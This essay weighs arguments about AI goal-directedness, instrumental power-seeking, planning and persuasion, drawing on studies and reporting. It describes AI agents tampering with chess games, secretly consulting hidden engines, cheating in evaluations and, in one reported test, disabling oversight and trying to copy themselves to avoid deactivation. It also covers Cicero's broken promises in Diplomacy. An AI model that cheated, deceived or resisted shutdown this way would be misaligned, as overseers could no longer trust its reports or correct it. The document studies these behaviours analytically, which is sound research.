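AlphaFold has a goal on one account but not on the other. If we treat the structure it predicts as a choice and the accuracy of that prediction as the outcome, we can predict its output very well by assuming that it aims at accuracy, so it would get a high MEG score. But AlphaFold does not plan, so it has no goal on the cognitive account, and the sense in which it does have one does not bear on whether it is dangerous.

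A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it take a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, and respond to the results. The behavioural account fits these agents well, because an agent instructed to repair a program will try a second approach if the first fails. It pursues something else when its instructions change, so any goal that stays the same is closer to "complete the assigned task" than to a particular outcome.

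It is harder to tell whether such an agent also has a goal on the cognitive account. It often writes out a plan, but its written reasoning doesn't reliably predict what it will do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments along with planted opportunities to cheat. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that would bind to another, and it came across the location of a colleague's finished designs. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next command opened the file.

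On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes how its researchers try to distinguish an ordinary mistake from a model pursuing its own goal against the operator's wishes. They examine what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had and what it wrote, and they check how its behaviour changes when they vary the run slightly. They treat the written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. This method combines the two accounts, and the varied runs are probably its most informative part.

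### Why chess programs don't resist shutdown

A goal becomes more worrying when it produces harmful instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve a further goal. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design, because it would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Programmers would not have to build in these tendencies. The robot would resist shutdown, for example, because it can't win games when it is switched off.

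Yet a user can close Stockfish in the middle of a winning attack, and Stockfish will do nothing to prevent it. Omohundro's robot, unlike Stockfish, can compare plans that involve its own off switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot wins 90% of the games it finishes, and that there is a 20% chance its owner will switch it off partway through a game. If it leaves the switch alone, it wins 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of its games. If it disables the switch first, it wins 90%, so a planner that compares these two plans will disable the switch.

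Stockfish never makes this comparison, because its world model (the representation it uses to predict what its actions will lead to) contains no switch, and its action space (the set of actions it can take) contains only chess moves. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so Stockfish scores zero for protecting the switch. Assuming that Stockfish aims for slow games doesn't help to predict its moves, even though a slow game keeps the program running longer.

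Omohundro's argument therefore depends on conditions that he largely took for granted. The system's world model has to include the switch and the effect of shutdown on the goal. The system needs an action that affects the switch, and its search has to consider plans that include that action. The gain from interfering also has to outweigh the loss. If the designers gave the robot a penalty for interference worth 0.3 of a win, disabling the switch would be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, less than the 0.72 for leaving it alone. In this example, any penalty above 0.18 would make leaving the switch alone the better option.

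Generality matters for the condition about the world model. Even a narrow system could learn about a single switch, but resisting people who can unplug a machine, change its passwords or call the police requires strategic awareness, which is a world model that represents the consequences of gaining or losing power over people and resources. Chess programs are safe partly because they are narrow. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and the people who run them, and an agent that can run commands can affect things beyond its task.

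### The Palisade chess study

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, put language models in roughly this position in early 2025. As TIME reported, the researchers asked seven models to beat Stockfish, which none of them could do by playing chess. Each model could run commands on the computer running the game and write its reasoning in a "scratchpad" before a move. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and counted how often it tried to tamper with the game.

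| Model | Tampering without hints from the researchers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | tried in 37% of trials, succeeded in 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | tried in 11%, never succeeded |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none, but tried when prompted |
| OpenAI o1, o3-mini | none |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | none |

In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Without being asked to, it then altered the computer's record of the position, and its opponent resigned. Interfering with the game had become a subgoal because it helped the model win, much as disabling the switch becomes a subgoal for Omohundro's robot.

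The percentages are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that companies change their models without notice, so the same test might later give different results. Preliminary tests had found higher rates for o1-preview, but the researchers excluded those results after the rates fell. Heavy demand for R1 made its service unstable, so the study probably underestimates how often R1 tampers. The newer and more powerful o1 did not tamper, which does not fit well with the idea that more capable systems automatically pursue goals more ruthlessly.

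Neither account of goals requires consciousness, and a program such as Stockfish can pursue a win without it. Alfaro, covering the chess study in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, nevertheless took the claim that models develop deceptive strategies without instruction to imply a basic form of consciousness. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said that cheating at chess was no reason to expect machines to take over the earth, but that making agents safe and trustworthy remained an unsolved problem.

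A stronger criticism is that the task invited the tampering. If somebody asks for a win that is impossible through honest play, and gives the assistant control of the computer, a literal-minded assistant might conclude that any method is allowed. Phan and colleagues tested this explanation in 2026 on a similar experiment by Dean Valentine, in which agents played Stockfish and could secretly consult another chess engine. The stated aim in the original instructions was to measure the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". With that wording, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the wording was changed to playing "other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is far too large to be chance.

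The wording does not explain everything. In their own board-game test, Phan and colleagues had agents play chess or Go against another language model from a favourable position, so they could win honestly. xAI's Grok 4.7 still tried to consult a hidden engine in every game, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, and Astra in 25%. Fable 5.1 did so in 2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. All of these agents can play the game and use a computer, so the differences presumably come mostly from how the companies trained them.

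The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from tests of hacking skill. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI defines cheating as breaking a stated rule or going beyond what the task allows in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, each based on 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the behaviour to training methods. It also cautioned that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive.

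Palisade's result is good evidence for premise 2. Few people would call o1-preview AGI, since OpenAI released it about a year before GPT-5, which scored 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Yet o1-preview found and pursued an unwanted way to reach the goal it was given. That goal came from the researchers and lasted for one game, and nobody was harmed. The study gives no evidence that such a system would keep a goal for weeks, or that it would treat a person's objections as another obstacle.

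### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro's successors wanted to show that most goal-directed systems would tend to seek power, whatever their goals. Thorstad thinks they conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

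The best-known attempt at a proof is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a toy version, a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying on. The proportion rises as more outcomes become available to a robot that stays on. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open by avoiding shutdown.

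Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces shutdown with a network of harmless states that the robot can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, it contains ten of the twelve possible outcomes, so going there is now the best choice for most goals. If this reasoning is right, engineers can make robots harmless by offering them Dreamland. The alternative is that a sensible robot would see that counting sheep in ten ways is hardly different from being off, in which case the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what it would do.

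He also objects that the theorem describes how an agent would behave if its values were shuffled, whereas an agent acts on the values it has, and training doesn't shuffle values at random. Even an agent that avoids shutdown might do so for a benign purpose, such as saving whales. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment.

These objections succeed against the theorem as a forecast, but Thorstad is attacking an argument for permanent human disempowerment, and large harm requires much less. The robot in the earlier calculation disables its switch because of one specific goal and one specific chance of interruption, so it would do this whether or not most possible goals had the same effect. His argument does establish that people who predict power-seeking need evidence about the systems that companies actually build.

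That evidence is mixed. The bank-robbery example suggests that a system with competing values would hold back, and Thorstad thinks language models have such values, or at least a good understanding of ours. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Claude Opus 5 also gave a sensible reason for leaving its colleague's file alone, and then immediately opened it, so a model's stated values are not enough to show how it will act.

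Researchers learn more from experiments in which they change the instructions. When Phan and colleagues added the words "Don't cheat!", Astra's average score on their cheating scale fell from 47% to 3%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. Astra seems to have something like a competing value that a short reminder can activate, and this value is much weaker in Gemini.

### Weakly goal-directed systems

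Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that the useful kind of goal-directedness is also the dangerous kind. In a 2022 essay she described a spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat, followed by one that also controls the windows. At the far end is a system that will do anything to keep the room at the right temperature, including paying for research, changing the local culture and building a mining empire. Businesses have good reasons to want systems that get tasks done, such as booking flights, but those reasons may only apply to systems well short of the far end.

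This is a serious objection to arguments that assume companies will build relentless maximisers because they will build agents. It is less reassuring about harm short of a takeover. Grace herself notes that humans may not be very far along the spectrum and are already alarming. The agents that tampered with chess games were not maximising anything either, and o1-preview did not tamper in most of its trials.

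Some evidence also suggests that training pushes systems further along the spectrum than customers would choose. Ladish told TIME that rewarding models for solving difficult problems trains them "to be relentless". Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than their successors, and took fewer of those they found. However, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the comparison, cheated least of the nine current agents, with an overall score of 11%. If companies can also train systems to be less relentless, where those systems fall on Grace's spectrum depends on what the companies reward and how carefully they check.

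### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

Yann LeCun objects that machines have no drive to preserve themselves. Animals have this drive because evolution eliminated those without it, and he sees no reason why intelligence alone would produce it in a machine that nobody had bred for survival. He thinks people who imagine an AI fighting for its life are projecting their own nature onto it.

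The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in a public exchange in 2019 that no such drive is necessary. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or care about itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Russell pointed out that this holds even in a toy world containing little more than a robot, a person who might switch it off and a button that stops the person. His example fills gaps in Omohundro's argument, which then works even for a very narrow system.

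LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a bare objective with no safeguards. That is a fair point about objectives people write deliberately, but training often rewards something slightly different from what the designers meant. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded when few dry tomatoes were visible. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Its designers were not foolish, but they had unintentionally rewarded blindness. TIME describes an experiment from December 2024 in which o1-preview, facing deactivation, disabled oversight mechanisms and tried unsuccessfully to copy itself to a new server. Such behaviour doesn't require a survival instinct, and it would be just as troublesome without one to an operator who wanted to turn the system off.

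LeCun is right that an instrumental reason to stay on is more fragile than an instinct. It disappears once the task is finished, and it can become a reason to shut down if the goal changes. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played noughts and crosses, and the most common form of cheating was to alter the record of the game in their own favour. When instructed not to lose, they frequently left the game, because they couldn't be beaten after leaving.

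## Whether planning among people requires general intelligence

Chess programs can plan without general intelligence partly because the rules of chess give them a perfect model of what each move does. Premise 3 requires a planner that works among people, and no comparable set of rules determines what people do. Whether such a planner must be generally intelligent depends mostly on how much of the world its model has to cover.

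### What changes away from the board

Suppose a system's goal is to get a town council to sell a piece of land, and the vote is six months away. Unlike chess, this task has no fixed rules, visible board or quick results. The system may not know which official can quietly block a sale, which councillor has promised her vote to somebody else, or who has shared information with whom since its last phone call.

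Minimax can assume that whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. That holds in chess but not with a councillor, who wants some things that the system could offer. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why these shared interests make training harder. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that practises against itself can find a strategy that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. One such program was superhuman at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but did poorly with several human players, because its style of play didn't fit what they expected from an ally.

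### The objection that planning is generality

One could conclude that planning well among people amounts to general intelligence. An obstacle to the land sale could come from property law, accounting, drainage, local gossip or a councillor's divorce. A planner that understands only some of these will eventually meet an obstacle it can't handle, and a planner that understands all of them sounds a lot like AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that AI is dangerous, but it also says that a system without a strong understanding of itself and the world won't have the knowledge to adapt when its plans meet significant obstacles.

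The reply is that a planner can be competent in one domain and no others. Self-driving cars, which 80,000 Hours also mentions, plan a route, follow it and adjust to obstacles. They do this among people who react to them and whose intentions they can't see, yet they can only drive. Their task is easier than the council's land sale, since most road users follow known rules and the car learns within seconds whether it judged a pedestrian correctly. Con artists can't show that a trick works without general intelligence, because even those who are brilliant at one trick and hopeless at everything else have a human being's general intelligence.

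A planner can also avoid many obstacles by choosing its targets. A system that must win over one particular council has to deal with whatever comes up there, but one that can try the same scheme on 10,000 councils can drop any that raise an unfamiliar difficulty. The objection is therefore strong for plans against a fixed target that resists, such as a government trying to shut the system down, but much weaker for harm that falls on whoever happens to be vulnerable.

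### How Cicero planned

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, is the best test of this reply, because it made plans involving other people and negotiated with them, but could only play the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players each control a European power and compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Players can use their armies to support each other's, so allies are valuable, but promises aren't binding.

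Cicero first predicted what the other players would do. It started from a model that imitated humans, which the researchers trained on records of online games. They had 125,261 games, about 40,000 of them with the players' messages. Imitation alone is fragile, since a model may learn accidental links between phrases and moves. Cicero therefore assumed that people partly follow human habit and partly do what is good for them:

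probability of an action ∝ τ × e<sup>Q/λ</sup>

Here τ is the probability from the imitation model, Q is how good the action would be for that player, and λ sets how closely people stick to habit. In an invented example, England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that England keeps the promise and a 20% chance that it attacks. Q is 0.3 for keeping the promise and 0.5 for attacking. With λ at 1, the predicted chance that England keeps its promise is 77%. It falls to 60% with λ at 0.2 and to 7% with λ at 0.05. Cicero repeated the calculation over many rounds because each player's best action depends on what the others are likely to do.

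It then chose the orders that did best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fitted the conversation so far. Bakhtin and colleagues show how this worked when Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce:

- If England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and pulled back its own fleet.
- If England answered that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90%, and attacked with its fleet while its armies guarded the coast.
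- If England demanded that France also move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies where they were, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

Finally, a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Its input included the orders Cicero planned to give and the orders it would try to get the other player to give, so the language model did not need the ability to pick good moves. Filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan even before filtering, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board position.

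Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, and nobody told its opponents that they faced a program. It averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. After a game, one player voiced a suspicion that an account might be a bot. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

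### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero largely honest, because it based its messages about the current turn on the orders it intended to give. Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems. They found a game in which Cicero made a commitment that, in their view, it never intended to keep. In another, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Cicero also lied about a girlfriend to explain a ten-minute absence caused by a technical fault.

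Cicero's design explains some of this. It recalculated its plan after every message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it minutes later. Promises about future turns were even less connected to its planning, because Cicero took its intentions for those turns from the model that imitated humans rather than from the planner. Its mention of a girlfriend presumably imitated the excuses people make. Players who relied on these messages were still misled, but most of the examples can be explained without a plan to mislead. The supposedly premeditated one is harder to explain this way.

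Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero and its human opponents broke their promises. They ran 24 games between humans and copies of Cicero, and used software to compare what players promised with what they then did. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real, so the comparison is rough, but Cicero probably misled people less often than its opponents did. The humans nevertheless suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and in only 7.1% of one another's.

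### Good strategy, mediocre persuasion

The same study asked humans to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. It counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a player then gave a suggested order that wasn't in the original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Results for the same starting position are more convincing. Playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and humans with 1.0, though with Italy the two were almost level. In a further 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication was worth only about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random old messages, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. The 0.2 difference could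 easily be due to chance.

These numbers may understate how persuasive Cicero is. The players in 2024 knew a program was taking part and became quite good at spotting it, whereas the league players in 2022 had not been warned. Copies of Cicero may also have less to gain from talking to each other than to people. Still, the findings of Wongkamjan and colleagues make it hard to call Cicero a master manipulator. It won mainly because it was better at working out where armies should go.

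Cicero refutes the strictest form of the objection. It planned successfully around six other Diplomacy players who talked, schemed and changed their minds, though it is not AGI. But it had a complete list of possible orders, a board that everyone could see, and thousands of recorded games to learn from. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's actions. It did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, which a system would need to do to carry out a fraud that takes months to set up.

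General language models can now play the full game too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that even fairly small models can complete games without special training, and that larger models tend to play better. The models played mainly against other language models, so the results don't show how well they would do against people. But the results suggest that a specialised system like Cicero is no longer the obvious way to build a planner that negotiates. This makes the conclusion about broad systems more relevant than the one about narrow systems, and the question is now how well broad systems plan.

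### Language models on planning tests

For years, researchers' answer was that language models couldn't plan. Researchers test planning with problems that have a complete formal description. In a delivery problem, for example, the description says which cities have a road between them and that driving moves a truck from one to the next. If a truck and a package are in Paris and the package has to reach London, a valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Software can check each step against the description.

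Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of this kind and gave them to language models and specialised planning programs. They also made a version that replaced all the meaningful names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings, so that the names gave no clues to the problem.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
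|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (specialised planner) | 234 | 234 |

These problems are far harder than the ones earlier models failed. A common older test involved rearranging at most five blocks, while the new set includes problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps.

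Memory of similar problems explains only part of the improvement. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight types of problem even with random names. On the four types it didn't recognise, it solved 141 problems with normal names and 134 with random names. But its skill is uneven. It solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the specialised planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The specialised planners also run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need a large cluster of chips.

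The planner Scorpion Maidu can plan deliveries or rover missions without understanding either, if somebody writes a description of the problem. This is good evidence that searching for a plan doesn't need general intelligence. For the land sale, the difficult part would be the description, because nobody can write down in advance what each councillor will do. A language model could at least draft a rough one from what it has read about councils. Corrêa and colleagues did not test how well models draft descriptions, since every problem in their set came with a complete one and nothing in the problems reacted to the plan.

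### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on longer tasks that are closer to real work, mostly in software. It records or estimates how long a skilled human needs for each task, then fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon may itself take much more or less than an hour, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time people need.

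METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every 207 days. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, and newer models have gone further. To complete a task of that length, an agent usually has to break the work into parts, keep track of them and change its approach when something fails, so the trend is evidence of better planning.

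Performance on coding tasks is weaker evidence about planning among people. A programmer can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works, but someone who phones a councillor has no such test of whether the call worked. METR's 2025 paper noted that agents seemed to struggle in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or they had to search for information. Those agents used models that are now old, and newer ones may struggle less.

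Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that the time humans take on METR's software tasks predicts well how difficult those tasks are for AI. They also warn that an increase in the time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't mean the same as an increase elsewhere. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles and concluded that a time horizon summarises performance on one benchmark and isn't a fixed property of the model. These findings don't show that an agent that can do five hours of programming can also manage five hours of delicate negotiation.

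### The arithmetic of long plans

Even a very reliable agent has trouble with a long plan if one mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p<sup>n</sup>. At 99% reliability per step, the chance falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69.

| Reliability per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
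|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

A plan of 500 steps would succeed less than 1% of the time if each step were 99% reliable, but about 61% of the time if each were 99.9% reliable. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps can reach the higher figure by noticing and repairing nine mistakes out of ten. A small improvement in recovery can therefore bring a large and rather sudden improvement in the success of long plans. However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that didn't reason before answering.

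Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% horizon) is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, whatever its reliability per step, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents do fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a task takes a human, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this well, with revised horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit, because its 80% horizon on the original tasks was 27 minutes, about an eleventh of its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

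### Why Opus 4.5's two horizons are so far apart

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

chance of success = e<sup>−(t/s)<sup>k</sup></sup>

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On this curve the ratio between the two horizons is 3.1<sup>1/k</sup>, which is between 6 and 7 for a typical agent and about 21 for humans. Opus 4.5's ratio of 11 would need a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for it was close to those for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and thought the small amount of data might explain it.

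If the failure rate really fell during a task, an agent that got through the first hour would be fairly unlikely to fail in the next ten, and long plans would be much less fragile than the simple arithmetic suggests. But a ratio above 3 can arise without any such fall, because an agent can be better at some tasks than others. For example, an agent's failure rate could stay constant during each task, while its chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of length on half of its tasks and with every 50 hours on the other half. Averaged over both kinds of task, success falls to 80% at about 22 minutes and to 50% at about 147 minutes, a ratio of nearly 7.

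*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If the 50% horizon on a METR-type curve is more than four times the 80% horizon, the curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task. Opus 4.5's ratio is well above four, so its curve alone cannot show whether its failure rate falls during a task.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. Independent luck would have produced about 60%. Zhao also analyzed such repeats and found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the analysis suggests that they rise, but that result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data,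 and it is less clear in METR's newer release.

The gap between Opus 4.5's horizons therefore probably reflects uneven ability more than bad luck. This matters for danger because an agent can overcome bad luck by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, but retrying doesn't help with a kind of task the agent always fails. Such weaknesses help the people defending a particular target if the agent's plan requires a task it can't do. They do little to protect the public from an agent that can choose tasks it is good at. For example, a fraud sent to a million strangers can do harm even if it succeeds with fewer than 1% of them.

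### Whether long-range planning would pay

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that even a superb long-range planner would have little advantage over people. They compared planning with weather forecasting. Powerful computers greatly improve forecasts for the next few days, but a forecast for a day several months ahead is hardly better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expected extra intelligence to bring smaller and smaller gains as plans got longer, partly because companies and countries involve many unpredictable people. On this view, an AI might be far better than a human at engineering but only slightly better, if at all, at running a company.

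They also thought that humans would face a scheming AI with help from other AI systems, not alone as people usually imagine. Those systems would handle tasks with quick, checkable results, such as finding holes in software. The schemer would win only if its long-range planning gave it a bigger advantage than all that help gave the humans. Long-range planning would also be hard to train, because if each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system practising 500-step plans would earn a reward in fewer than one attempt in 100.

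Barak and Edelman also cited Swedish army entrance tests, on which male chief executives and politicians scored lower on average than men in professions such as medicine. Critics answered that boards and voters choose leaders for several qualities, including charisma and luck, which pulls down the average on any single one. The scores also don't measure abilities far beyond the human range. On manipulation, Barak and Edelman remarked that a human's greater intelligence is of limited use in getting a bone away from a dog. One reader replied that a human is still much better at this than another dog, since a human can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more.

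The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the comparison with weather because weather varies around a roughly stable average, while wealth and technology can keep growing, so an early advantage may not disappear. Someone who can't predict next year's markets may still know that more money will help. Another critic pointed out that an AI with no advantage in long plans would use short ones, such as using superior engineering skills to break into computers.

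A planner can also pursue a goal that is years away through a series of short plans, without predicting the whole future at the start. A ship can spend a month crossing an ocean with forecasts that are good for a week, because the captain gets a new forecast every day and changes course. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes turning a planning tool into an agent in much the same way, by telling it to keep thinking of actions that make some goal more likely and to carry them out.

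Barak and Edelman are probably right that elaborate schemes with many moves and countermoves tend to fail in the real world. They were arguing against the scenario in which AI systems take over from humanity, and they accepted that people will use AI to do harm. A three-week fraud or a weekend break-in is short enough for skill to make a large difference. Over longer periods, an agent can get around the limits of forecasting by replanning, but its errors can still accumulate, so it has to keep to its goal and correct its mistakes in every round.

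## How well AI systems persuade people

Premise 3 requires skill at persuasion as well as planning. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, and manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Cicero won at Diplomacy despite being a mediocre persuader, but it dates from 2022. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If he was right, the part of premise 3 about persuasion is true.

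Most experiments on this question work the same way. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They chat with an AI system that argues for the statement, then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. If the first group's average ends up 10 points above the control group's, the effect is 10 points. That could mean everyone moved by 10 points, or one person in five moved by 50.

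### From equality to an advantage

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. The review found that AI and humans were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents also received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human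 who didn't have it, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the personal information, GPT-4 did not reliably beat the human debaters, and having it did not make the humans more persuasive.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could earn a reward in an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with an incentive to succeed. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, so participants did better when it argued for right answers and worse when it argued for wrong ones. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, but the humans' did not.

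In another group of experiments, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and matched each with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). About one participant in 10 there, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a changed voting intention (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). The chatbots had these effects even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The reported results don't include a human campaigner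 having the same conversations, so they don't show whether a person would have done as well.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants chatted by text with either an AI system or a human, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

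| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found none who was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems.

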